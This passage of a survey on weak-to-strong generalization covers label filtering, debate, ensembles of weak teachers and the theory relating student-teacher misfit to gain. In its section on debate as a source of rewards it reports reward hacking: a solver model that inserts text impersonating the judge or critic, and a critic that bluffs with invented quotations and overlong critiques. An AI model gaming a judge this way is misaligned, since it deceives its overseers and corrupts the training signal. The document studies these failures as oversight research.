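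Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which measures improvement from the student's score before any training, whereas PGR measures it from the teacher's score. In this case the student started at 73.8% and the teacher scored 43.1%. The random weak labels recovered only 12% of the possible improvement, but their PGR would be 83%. A student with no training at all would have a PGR of 81%, so recovery is the more informative measure whenever the student is already far ahead of its teacher.

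Filtering succeeded here after failing at OpenAI and EleutherAI, probably because this filter used outside information. In the same OLMo pairing, a filter that had learned from correct answers elsewhere recovered 96%, whereas keeping the answers the teacher was most confident about recovered only 18%, barely more than picking at random.

Filtering can also leave the student with little practice on hard questions, because a weak teacher's correct answers are mostly to easy ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that plain filtering on mathematics problems lowered the quality of the questions and led to weak results on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and it reached a PGR of 100% with some models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that their filter favors easy examples, but they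 count this as a benefit, because the student in effect learns the easy material first. On their mathematics tests, the filtered labels recovered 89% to 93% of the improvement from correct labels, so a good enough filter can favor easy questions and still work well.

Both selective training and trust functions need correct answers to some other set of questions, which is reasonable because people supervising a very capable AI could still check its easier work. Both methods also need judgments learned on questions people can check to hold on questions they can't, which is a harder requirement to meet. The P(IK) classifier that Lang and colleagues trained on ARC transferred well to SciQ, with an AUC of 89%, where 50% is chance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems much harder for the model, its AUC was 48%, so it predicted which questions the model could answer only about as well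 as chance. Trust functions transferred between datasets in the same format, but they got worse when Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied them to a different kind of task, such as moving from multiple-choice questions to chess.

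## Debate and ensembles as sources of better weak labels

Researchers can also improve the labels without changing how the student is trained. Some let the weak supervisor consult a stronger model before labeling, usually by having two copies of that model debate the answer. Others combine several weak supervisors. Both approaches have improved students' accuracy in some experiments, usually by no more than a few points. With debate, it is unclear how much of the result still comes from weak supervision, because a strong model helps produce the labels.

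Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who may know much less than either of them decides who is right. The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A judge who couldn't answer the question alone might still recognize a false claim once the other debater has exposed it. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the weak supervisor acts as the judge, and the student trains on its verdicts as weak labels.

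### A small judge and two larger debaters

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this about two months after OpenAI's paper, in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. They used the SciQ science questions, again in yes-or-no form. The judge was Qwen-1.8B-Chat, and the debaters were two copies of the larger Qwen-7B, which was also the student's starting model. Neither the judge nor the debaters were trained for the task.

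1. One copy of Qwen-7B explained why the proposed answer was right, and the other explained why it was wrong.
2. In two further rounds, each copy revised its explanation after reading the other's.
3. The judge read the latest pair of explanations and replied "yes" or "no".
4. The student trained on 5,000 of these verdicts, half of them "yes" and half "no".

Debate made the labels worse. The judge was right 67.6% of the time without debate, 64.2% after one round and 66.7% after three. The student's accuracy was 82.6% without debate, 81.9% after one round and 82.2% after three.

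In one failure, the judge had to decide whether "hydrogen" was the correct answer to a question about what organic chemistry studies. Asked directly, it rejected the answer and explained that the subject is organic compounds. It changed its reply to "yes" after reading one argument that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living things and another that organic chemistry concerns compounds containing carbon. Sang and colleagues suggest that the longer text was too much for such a small model, and also that debate may not suit questions with objective answers. The second explanation seems less likely, because later experiments found gains on SciQ itself and on programming problems.

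Debate worked less well than a simpler method, in which Qwen-7B wrote neutral background knowledge about each question for the judge to read before answering. The judge's accuracy rose to 74.9% and the student's to 84.8%. Combining the judge's answers from 11 such runs raised these figures to 76.8% and 85.1%. So the small judge could use the larger model's knowledge, but apparently not when it came as two opposing arguments.

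### Teachers trained to read debates

Debate worked better when the teacher was larger and had learned to use it. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), two copies of Qwen-14B debated each item for three turns. Debater A argued for its assigned side, B argued for the other side and listed flaws in A's case, and A replied. In one debate, B claimed that electromagnets only hold and manipulate magnetic materials and are too weak to lift scrap iron, and A pointed out that lifting is one of their uses.

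Lang and colleagues then attached the transcript to the question and finetuned a Qwen-7B teacher on correct labels, so that it learned how to weigh the two sides. The teacher's prediction took the place of a judge's verdict. They trained four teachers this way, each with its own set of debates, and averaged their predictions to get the weak labels. The student was another Qwen-14B.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first row is a Qwen-7B teacher without debate, the last is the ceiling, and the rows between them are students.

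| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Naive finetuning | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| One teacher, one debate per item | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Four teachers sharing one debate | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
| Four teachers with separate debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

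The full method raised PGR from 44% to 76% on SciQ, from 51% to 69% on BoolQ and from 30% to 57% on CosmosQA. The accuracy gains over naive finetuning were only 0.6 to 1.1 points, but they produced large increases in PGR because the gap between teacher and ceiling was under 4 points everywhere. On AnthropicHH, a public dataset of human preferences, PGR doubled from 35% to 70%, but even the ceiling was about as accurate as guessing, so this result is not useful evidence about debate.

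A single teacher with a single debate per item improved on naive finetuning by at most 0.2 points. Having four teachers share that debate added at most another 0.2. Most of the improvement, another 0.4 to 0.8 points, appeared only when the four teachers read different debates. Lang and colleagues conclude that the ensemble works because the arguments are diverse. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't include an ensemble of four teachers without debates, so it can't show how much varied teachers would have achieved without the strong model's help. It also lacks error bars, which matter for differences this small.

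Two one-sided alternatives to debate were also tested. In consultancy, a single copy of the strong model argues for an answer chosen at random. In market-making, it argues against the answer the weak teacher would have picked. Neither was consistently better than naive finetuning, which suggests that having an opponent matters. However, both ran for only one turn, and a consultant assigned a random answer defends the wrong one half the time. Extending the debates beyond three turns lowered accuracy, apparently because the debaters could no longer handle the long transcripts.

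### Ensembles without a stronger model

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. It helps when the models make different mistakes, because one model's mistake then has less effect on the average. Ensembling doesn't use the strong model, so it gives some idea of how much weak models alone can improve the labels.

Sang and colleagues tested two standard ensemble methods with GPT-2 models on SciQ. In bagging, each teacher trains on a different random sample of the labeled data, and the teachers then vote on labels. Using seventeen GPT-2-small teachers instead of one raised label accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. The GPT-2-medium student gained 1.9 points and the GPT-2-large student 1.2, but the GPT-2-XL student did not improve. With seven GPT-2-medium teachers, the GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL students each gained about a point. These gains are about as large as those from the full debate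 method, so omitting a debate-free ensemble from the comparison is a serious gap.

More accurate labels did not always produce a better student. Combining predictions from different layers of GPT-2-medium gave labels that were 71.9% accurate, compared with 71.4% for bagging, but the students trained on them scored 0.6 and 0.7 points lower than those trained on the bagging labels. The kind of mistake matters as well as the number, which would be expected if students learn their teachers' recurring errors.

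Boosting trains teachers one after another, and each concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. This failed with GPT-2-small. With AdaBoost, a boosting method, accuracy fell from 68.5% for the first teacher to 52% for the third, barely better than guessing. The later teachers saw mostly hard examples and never learned the task properly.

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, made boosting work with larger teachers that write out their answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the method gives more weight to the individual tokens that earlier teachers got wrong. Each teacher's vote depends on its weighted error rate ε and on the error rate ε₀ of the pretrained model before any finetuning. Their formula simplifies to

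α = log((1 − ε) / ε) − log((1 − ε₀) / ε₀)

The vote α is positive whenever the new teacher makes fewer errors than the pretrained model. Ordinary AdaBoost requires an error rate below 50%, which is hard to reach when the model must pick the next token from thousands. If the pretrained model is wrong 40% of the time, a teacher with a 30% error rate gets a vote of 0.44 and one with a 20% error rate gets 0.98. The ensemble adds up the teachers' next-token probabilities, weighted by their votes, and chooses from the result.

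The teachers were Qwen2.5-3B models trained on half of each dataset. Their ensemble labeled the other half, and a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on both halves. Because the student also saw the correct labels on the first half, Agrawal and colleagues report the strong model's accuracy when trained on those labels alone. Accuracy is again in percent.

| | ARC | Quartz | Math-mc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weak teacher | 54.0 | 81.3 | 61.7 |
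| Ensemble of weak teachers | 57.0 | 85.2 | 64.0 |
| Strong model, correct half only | 56.0 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| Student, adding the single teacher's labels | 56.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| Student, adding the ensemble's labels | 58.7 | 88.1 | 65.0 |
| Strong ceiling | 59.4 | 88.8 | 65.9 |

The single teacher's labels added little to what the strong model learned from the correct half, and nothing on the mathematics questions. The ensemble's labels added 2 to 5 points. Students trained on the ensemble's labels also recovered a larger share of the gap, even measured from the ensemble's higher score. On ARC, PGR was 51% with the single teacher and 71% with the ensemble. The ensemble therefore did more than raise the starting point, though the remaining gap was only 2.3 points.

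The ensemble closed less of the gap to the student's ceiling when the teachers trained only on easy questions and the student had to learn hard ones, which is closer to the situation of people supervising very capable AI. On hard ARC questions, the ensemble improved the student by 1.3 points but left it 4.5 points below its ceiling.

### Several specialists for one student

A group of specialists may know more than any one generalist. Liu and Alahi (2024) applied this idea to images in *Co-Supervised Learning*. They divided the thousand ImageNet categories among two, four or eight weak teachers, all built on AlexNet, so that with eight teachers each covered 125 categories. The student was a classifier on top of DINOv2, a newer version of the network family OpenAI used in its image experiment.

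It is hard to choose the right specialist for each image, because a bird specialist shown a truck will still label it as a bird. Liu and Alahi had no correct labels to guide the choice, so they used the student's predictions. The student first trains on a generalist's labels. For each image, the method then picks the specialist whose prediction is closest to the student's, and the student trains on that specialist's label. The method also discards labels that differ too much from the student's predictions. The process repeats with narrower specialists as the student improves.

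If the specialist had been chosen using the correct answers, each doubling of the number of teachers would have raised label accuracy by more than 5 points. The student's choices achieved about two thirds of that improvement. With eight specialists and the filtering step, PGR was more than 15 points higher than with one teacher. On DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches, paintings and other styles, six specialists raised PGR by 14 to 17 points.

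These gains are larger than most language ensembles have achieved, but some of the added information comes from the student. When the student chooses one of eight equally sized groups, it supplies 3 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify one category in a thousand, and the specialist supplies the rest. Liu and Alahi tested only image recognition and leave open whether the method would work for language or reward modeling, where it may be harder to divide the work into specialties.

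### Debate as a source of rewards

In 2026, two groups studied using debate to produce the training signal for reinforcement learning. Earlier results had been mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes debate's effects in that study as weak or absent when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

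Elasky and colleagues tried a different format, in which a strong model proposed a solution and a critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. They tested both conditions on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones.

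The critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings. The gains were 14 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, 16 with Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and 14 with Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B. A simpler prompt halved the Qwen gain. Debate had no measurable effect in the other two pairings.

In the successful pairings, unlike the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Without a critic, the gpt-oss-20B judge in one of the unsuccessful pairings did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise mostly summarized what the critic had said. A later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), says that the judge must be above some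 threshold of capability for debate to help. That would also explain why debate did not help Qwen-1.8B-Chat on SciQ.

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and that letting the proposer and critic answer each other made no measurable difference. They measured only the accuracy of the verdicts and did not train a model on them.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces human raters with an AI judge. A student finetuned on fixed labels can only copy the mistakes in them, but a model in reinforcement learning keeps trying new responses, so it can discover what the judge wrongly rewards and do more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

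The student, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems and played both solver and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training. For each solution, the judge read the critique and then voted eight times. If six votes favored the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25, so each gained only at the other's expense.

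Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This is probably the most useful result, because a supervisor without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

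Peak accuracy was also higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap. They measure the gap from the student trained without a critic, whereas the 2023 definition of PGR measures it from the weak supervisor. The judge model solved 66.7% of the problems on its own, so PGR by that definition would be about 56% without the critic and 76% with it. These figures come from only three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one on correct answers.

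With the standard judge, letting the solver rebut the critique did not help, which agrees with the finding on verdicts alone. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, a critique was better than none, and adding a rebuttal improved results further, nearly making up for the weaker judge. The rebuttal probably helped because the critic had learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution, and the solver could now respond. The solver's rebuttals also had faults, including text in capital letters and accusations against the critic.

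The debaters also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favored. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic, like the solver, could thus hack the judge, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this when nothing limits the debaters.

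### How much of this is weak supervision?

In the 2023 design, the labels contain only what the small model can work out, so anything the student gets right beyond that comes from the student. With debate, the labels can also contain what the debaters know. In the two experiments that trained students on debate-assisted labels, the debaters were the same pretrained model as the student, so that model's knowledge could pass through the arguments into the labels and back into the student. In the extreme case, a weak teacher could copy the strong model's answers, and the student might score a high PGR even though the teacher had contributed nothing.

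The background-knowledge experiment by Sang and colleagues shows part of this effect. Help from Qwen-7B raised the teacher's accuracy by 7.3 points. The resulting better labels raised the student's accuracy by 2.2 points, so its lead over the teacher shrank from 15.0 points to 9.9.

The same calculation can't be done for Lang and colleagues' experiment, because they measure PGR from the teacher without debate and don't report how accurate the debate-assisted teachers were. If those teachers together scored 91.5% on SciQ, for instance, the student's PGR measured from them would be 58% rather than 76%. Another useful comparison would be a student trained on the strong model's own answers, because if it did equally well, the weak teacher would have been unnecessary.

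There is some reason to think the weak teacher contributes. The debaters argue for both answers, so the transcript doesn't directly state which one the strong model believes, and the teacher still has to choose. But the debater defending the wrong answer may argue noticeably worse, and teachers finetuned on correct labels can learn to spot that. They would then work much like the probes that EleutherAI trained on a strong model's internal activations, except that they read its arguments.

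The best defense of strong-model help is that real supervisors would have it. People checking the work of a very capable AI would surely ask other AI systems to point out errors, so an experiment that forbids this is less realistic. It also doesn't matter for safety whether knowledge passes back to the student through the labels, as long as the student ends up doing what its supervisors want. This is a good argument for using debate, but the resulting PGR still isn't comparable with one from an unaided teacher, because the two figures measure different things.

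The defense also assumes that the helper is honest enough, or that its opponent will expose it when it isn't. Kenton and colleagues tested this mildly by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training on the judge's rewards overrode the instruction, and the solver returned to solving problems correctly. When they instructed the critic to mislead a weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept accepting them, though the solver still improved. A model that had learned to deceive in pursuit of its own goals would be a harder test. Debaters built from the same model may also share a misconception, in which case neither is likely to point it out.

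Human judges may benefit more from debate than small models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The initial accuracy was below chance partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer.

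Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 and appeared to hurt Claude Sonnet 4, and most showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85% accuracy, so they had less room to improve than people did. Experiments with AI judges may therefore understate how much debate could help human supervisors. But people who had read the debates were still wrong about 42% of the time. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers by weighted voting, the groups were wrong on about a third of the questions, so a student model would have to learn from very noisy labels.

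## Why a student can beat its teacher: gain as disagreement

In the basic experiment nobody corrects the weak labels, so it isn't obvious why a student trained to reproduce them should become more accurate than the teacher that produced them. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives a geometric explanation. Under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount of disagreement that remains between the student and the teacher's labels after training, which the paper calls the misfit.

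### The inequality and its proof

Charikar and colleagues study regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. They measure the distance between two functions as the average squared difference between their predictions:

d(f, g) = average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs x

The teacher's and student's errors are their distances from the true function, and the misfit is the distance between student and teacher. The result depends on three assumptions.

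1. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds if pretraining has fixed the strong model's internal features and finetuning adjusts only a final linear layer.
2. The true function is in that set. Researchers call this realizability.
3. Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher over all inputs, and not just over a limited sample.

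The teacher can be any function at all. The result is then

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

To prove it, write S for the student, W for the weak teacher and T for the truth. Expanding the square gives

d(W, T) = d(S, T) + d(S, W) + 2 · average of (T − S)(S − W)

The inequality follows if the last average is not negative. Imagine moving the student a fraction t of the way toward the truth, to S + t(T − S). By convexity, the student could have learned this new function. But S was the closest available function to the teacher, so the new one can't be closer. Its distance from the teacher is

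d(S, W) + 2t · average of (T − S)(S − W) + t² · d(S, T)

This must be at least d(S, W) for every t between 0 and 1. If we subtract d(S, W), divide by t and let t shrink to zero, only the average remains, so it can't be negative.

### An example in the plane

Suppose a task has only two inputs, and the correct prediction for both is 0. Any model is then a point in the plane, with its two predictions as coordinates, and the truth is at (0, 0). For simplicity, we add the squared errors instead of averaging them.

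The teacher is at (3, 4), so its squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. The student can vary its first prediction, but its features force the second to be 0, so it can only reach points on the horizontal axis. The closest of these to the teacher is (3, 0). The student's squared error is therefore 9, which equals the teacher's error of 25 minus the misfit of 16.

Geometrically, training projects the teacher onto the set of functions the student can learn. The student copies the teacher's mistake on the first input in full. It avoids the mistake on the second input without identifying which labels are wrong, because no function it can learn reproduces that mistake.

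Gain and misfit are equal here because the student's set is a whole line. If the student could reach only points between −1 and 1 on the axis, it would end at (1, 0) with an error of 1. The misfit would be 4 + 16 = 20 and the gain 25 − 1 = 24, so the gain can exceed the misfit.

Training minimizes the misfit, and a larger misfit means a larger gain only if it remains after the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can. A student placed at (10, 0), for example, would have a misfit of 65 but an error of 100, four times its teacher's. The theorem therefore doesn't justify pushing a student away from its teacher. The confidence loss does reduce agreement with the teacher, and Charikar and colleagues regard its success as support for the general idea that gain comes from disagreement, but their proof doesn't cover that loss.

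### When the student can copy everything

If the student can reach every point in the plane, it ends at (3, 4), where the teacher is, so both misfit and gain are zero. For the theorem to guarantee a gain, the student's set of functions must contain the truth and leave out at least some of the teacher's mistakes. Making the student more flexible makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

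The theory therefore fits a frozen model with a new final layer better than it fits OpenAI's main language experiments, in which finetuning changed the whole model. A large network could represent its teacher's errors, but Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of them. Something other than capacity must therefore limit what a student learns in a short finetuning run.

A limited supply of labels may let a student beat its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes a linear student that has the same abilities as its teacher and trains to convergence. The student still beats the teacher if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. With too few, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise. This doesn't contradict the zero-misfit case, which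 assumes unlimited labels.

### How well misfit predicted the gain

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. A random neural network defined the true features, and each of 100 tasks was a random linear function of them. The teacher used features from a 2-layer network and the student used features from an 8-layer network, both pretrained on ten other tasks. They plotted gain against misfit and found that the two were nearly equal.

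In one version, the student had the exact true features. Gain and disagreement are then nearly guaranteed to be equal, because the student fits a linear layer and can represent the true function. The version with learned features is a better test because the student could represent the true function only approximately, and gain still closely matched disagreement. The match also held when the researchers added a nonlinear function after the final layer, which makes the student's set of possible functions non-convex.

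They then swapped the two networks, so that the 8-layer model taught the 2-layer one. The misfit now matched the accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut pretraining to five tasks of 250 examples each. With so little data, the 8-layer network learned worse features than the 2-layer one, and as the student it did worse than its teacher by roughly the misfit. Neither size alone nor misfit is therefore enough to tell which model is stronger.

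On real data, the gain broadly followed the misfit when models predicted properties of molecules, scores for English learners' essays and ratings in French reviews of public services. In the molecule experiments, Charikar and colleagues also tested a rule for choosing among teachers. They trained the same strong model separately on labels from each of eight small teachers, then picked the teacher for which teacher error minus misfit was lowest. This difference would be an upper limit on the student's error if the theorem's assumptions held.

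| Dataset | Upper limit for the chosen teacher | Actual error of its student | Lowest error among the eight students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule was useful for ranking students, since it picked the best one on two datasets and the fourth best on FreeSolv. But it failed as a limit on the error. Two of the three limits in the table are negative, which a squared error can't be. All 24 students across the three datasets had a higher average error than their limit, so the misfit overstated the gain for each of them. On Lipop, the average errors exceeded the limits by only 0.04 to 0.17.

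A more general version of the theorem allows for such failures by adding error terms. If the student's best possible error with correct labels is ε, one term grows with √ε, which is 0.1 when ε is 0.01. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels. The added terms are large enough to make the guarantee weak in practice, even when the predicted ranking is right.

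The rule also requires the teacher's true error, which can't be measured without correct labels. Anyone with enough correct labels to grade the teacher on the relevant questions could use them to grade the students directly. Charikar and colleagues also don't compare their rule with choosing the most accurate teacher.

### From squared error to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, where a model outputs probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the result to this case in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. Their starting point is a family of distance measures called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a strictly convex curve ψ:

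D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

This is the height of the curve at x above the tangent line drawn at y. Taking ψ(x) = x² gives the squared difference (x − y)². Taking ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives the KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities. The projection argument works for every Bregman divergence, so with the same assumptions

KL(truth ‖ student) ≤ KL(truth ‖ teacher) − KL(student ‖ teacher)

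Cross-entropy differs from KL divergence only by a term that is the same for both models, so the student's cross-entropy loss is also lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

The misfit term is the reverse KL divergence because the student comes first, so the guarantee applies to a student trained with reverse KL and not to one trained in the usual way. Yao and colleagues independently proved the same inequality. The direction may matter less in practice, since *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from the same year, reports experiments on artificial data in which gain was close to misfit in both directions.

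Suppose two questions are equally common and the true chance of "yes" is 60% for each. The teacher gives 90% for one and 50% for the other, while the student can only give the same probability for both. Training with reverse KL averages the teacher's log-odds, so the student gives 75%. The average KL divergence from the truth falls from 0.166 for the teacher to 0.054 for the student. The gain and the misfit are both 0.112.

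The student's loss has improved, but its answer to the first question is "yes" at both 90% and 75%. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their theorem guarantees lower loss but not higher accuracy, although the two usually move together.

Classification also breaks the convexity assumption. A standard classifier passes a linear score through the sigmoid function σ, which turns it into a probability along a single S-shaped curve. The average of two such curves that rise at different places has a flat step in the middle, and no single sigmoid has that shape. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's solution is to give the student k classifiers on top of the same features and let it learn a weighted average of their probabilities:

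p(x) = λ₁σ(w₁·h(x)) + … + λₖσ(wₖ·h(x))

Here h(x) stands for the strong model's features, and the weights λ are positive and add up to 1. The guarantee holds up to an error proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of classifiers, so halving the error takes four times as many classifiers. With c classes, the error is proportional to √(c/k). The proof still requires realizability, and it also requires that the classifiers' probabilities not get too close to 0 or 1.

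Mulgund and Pabbaraju used 100 classifiers in their main experiments. On artificial data, gain and misfit were again nearly equal, though the match was noisier with 100 classes than with two. They also used GPT-2 to supervise three larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had higher misfit and lower loss. Image experiments with AlexNet as the teacher showed the same trend.

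But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this mainly to a failure of realizability, because even strong models trained on correct labels had a substantial test loss. Gain and misfit matched much more closely when they graded teacher and student against the best strong model's predictions instead of the correct answers. This supports their diagnosis, but the comparison replaces the correct answers, which a real supervisor would care about, with predictions the student can represent.

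*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* drops both convexity and realizability. It treats the teacher as random, since a different training sample would have produced a slightly different teacher, and averages over the possible teachers and students. The inequality becomes

average student error ≤ average teacher error − average misfit + ε

The extra term ε disappears if the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the teachers that could have led to that student. Such a student avoids its own teacher's random errors but keeps any error that all the teachers share. As a rough test, the researchers averaged the labels of several teachers trained on separate parts of the data. Students trained on the averaged labels had a lower loss than students of single teachers.

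The paper also gives a linear example in which ε vanishes as the student becomes much larger than its teacher. The gain approaches B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of the teacher's random parameters and γ is the number of weak labels divided by the number of those parameters. With B = 1 and half as many labels as parameters, the gain is 0.5. As the number of labels approaches the number of parameters, the gain falls to zero, because the student can reconstruct its teacher.

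This example is less encouraging than it sounds, because the non-random part of the teacher's predictions shrinks to nothing as the models grow, leaving mostly noise. A student that always predicted zero would gain the full B, more than the trained student gains.

### What misfit can tell a supervisor

Researchers can measure misfit on new inputs without knowing any correct answers, which makes it attractive for supervising a model whose work people can't check. Yao and colleagues prove, without assuming convexity or realizability, that the gain is at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. A student that hardly disagrees with its teacher has therefore gained little.

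A large misfit can occur whether the student is better or worse than its teacher. In the example in the plane, a supervisor might know that the teacher's error is 25 and the misfit is 16, but not whether the truth lies on the student's axis. The student's error would be 1 if the truth were at (3, −1) and 81 if it were at (3, 9). The supervisor can conclude that the error is 9 only by assuming that the truth is on the axis.

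Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, identify what is missing. For a student that fits a linear layer by least squares, with unlimited weak labels, their result amounts to

gain = misfit − 2 · average of truth × (teacher − student)

If the student can represent the true function, the last average is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise the average can be positive or negative, and unlabeled data isn't enough to determine which.

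Li and Cai show this with three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z, and the misfit is 1. If the truth is ½u + v, the student has dropped something correct, and its error is 4.25 compared with the teacher's 3.25. If the truth is −½u − v, the student has dropped a mistake, and its error is 8.25 compared with the teacher's 11.25. Both models make the same predictions in the two cases, so without correct labels, no method can reliably do better than a coin toss at telling whether the student has improved.

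A more accurate teacher can also produce a worse student. In the plane, a teacher at (4, 0) has an error of 16 and is more accurate than the one at (3, 4). But the student can copy the first teacher's entire mistake, so the student's error is 16 instead of 9. The teacher with the largest gain isn't always the best choice either. A teacher at (10, 20) produces a gain of 400 but leaves the student with an error of 100. Li and Cai prove that combining teachers according to the teachers' own errors can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best combination. Their result may help explain why more accurate labels sometimes produced worse students in the ensemble experiments.

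To learn whether a given student beat its teacher, a supervisor needs only a good estimate of the one unknown average, which a random sample of correct labels can provide. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 750 labels were enough to get the sign of every gain right 90% of the time, depending on how many teachers there were and how much their disagreements with the student overlapped. These simulations used artificial data and linear students. The sample also has to include the kinds of questions on which student and teacher disagree. If people can't answer those questions, they can't tell from the misfit whether the student is right.

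## What pretraining and data must supply, and the proven limits

The misfit inequality doesn't explain why a strong model could represent the truth but not all of its teacher's mistakes. Other theories offer explanations based on the data or on what the student learned during pretraining. Some also include proofs that certain errors remain no matter how many weak labels the student gets.

### Correcting a label from its neighbors

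A student may avoid its teacher's mistakes because it treats similar examples alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) developed this idea with a crude teacher for film reviews. (The lead author is Hunter Lang, not the Hao Lang of the debate and selective-training papers.) The teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the two appear equally often.

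This rule would label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive but correctly label its paraphrase, "a horrible waste of two hours", negative. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't fit both labels. If most labels in such a neighborhood of paraphrases are right, the student fits the data best by answering "negative" to both.

How well this works depends on a property called expansion. Take any sizable share p of the correctly labeled examples, and find the wrongly labeled examples that are their neighbors. If these always make up at least a share c × p of all the wrongly labeled ones, the expansion is c. The theorem needs this to hold only for groups of examples that some possible student would separate from the rest. For a student that always gives neighbors the same answer, and that fits the weak labels reasonably well, it gives

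student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the share of weak labels that are wrong. With α = 0.11, c = 0.85 and a disagreement of 0.12, the student's error is at most about 0.09, which is lower than the teacher's. The full formula adds a penalty for examples on which the student is inconsistent. A more general version requires only that the student give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbors.

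Here, more disagreement with the teacher raises the limit, whereas in the misfit inequality it measured the gain. The two results are compatible because a student that is consistent across paraphrases can't copy many of the teacher's mistakes, so any disagreement beyond what comes from avoiding those mistakes is likely to be the student's own error.

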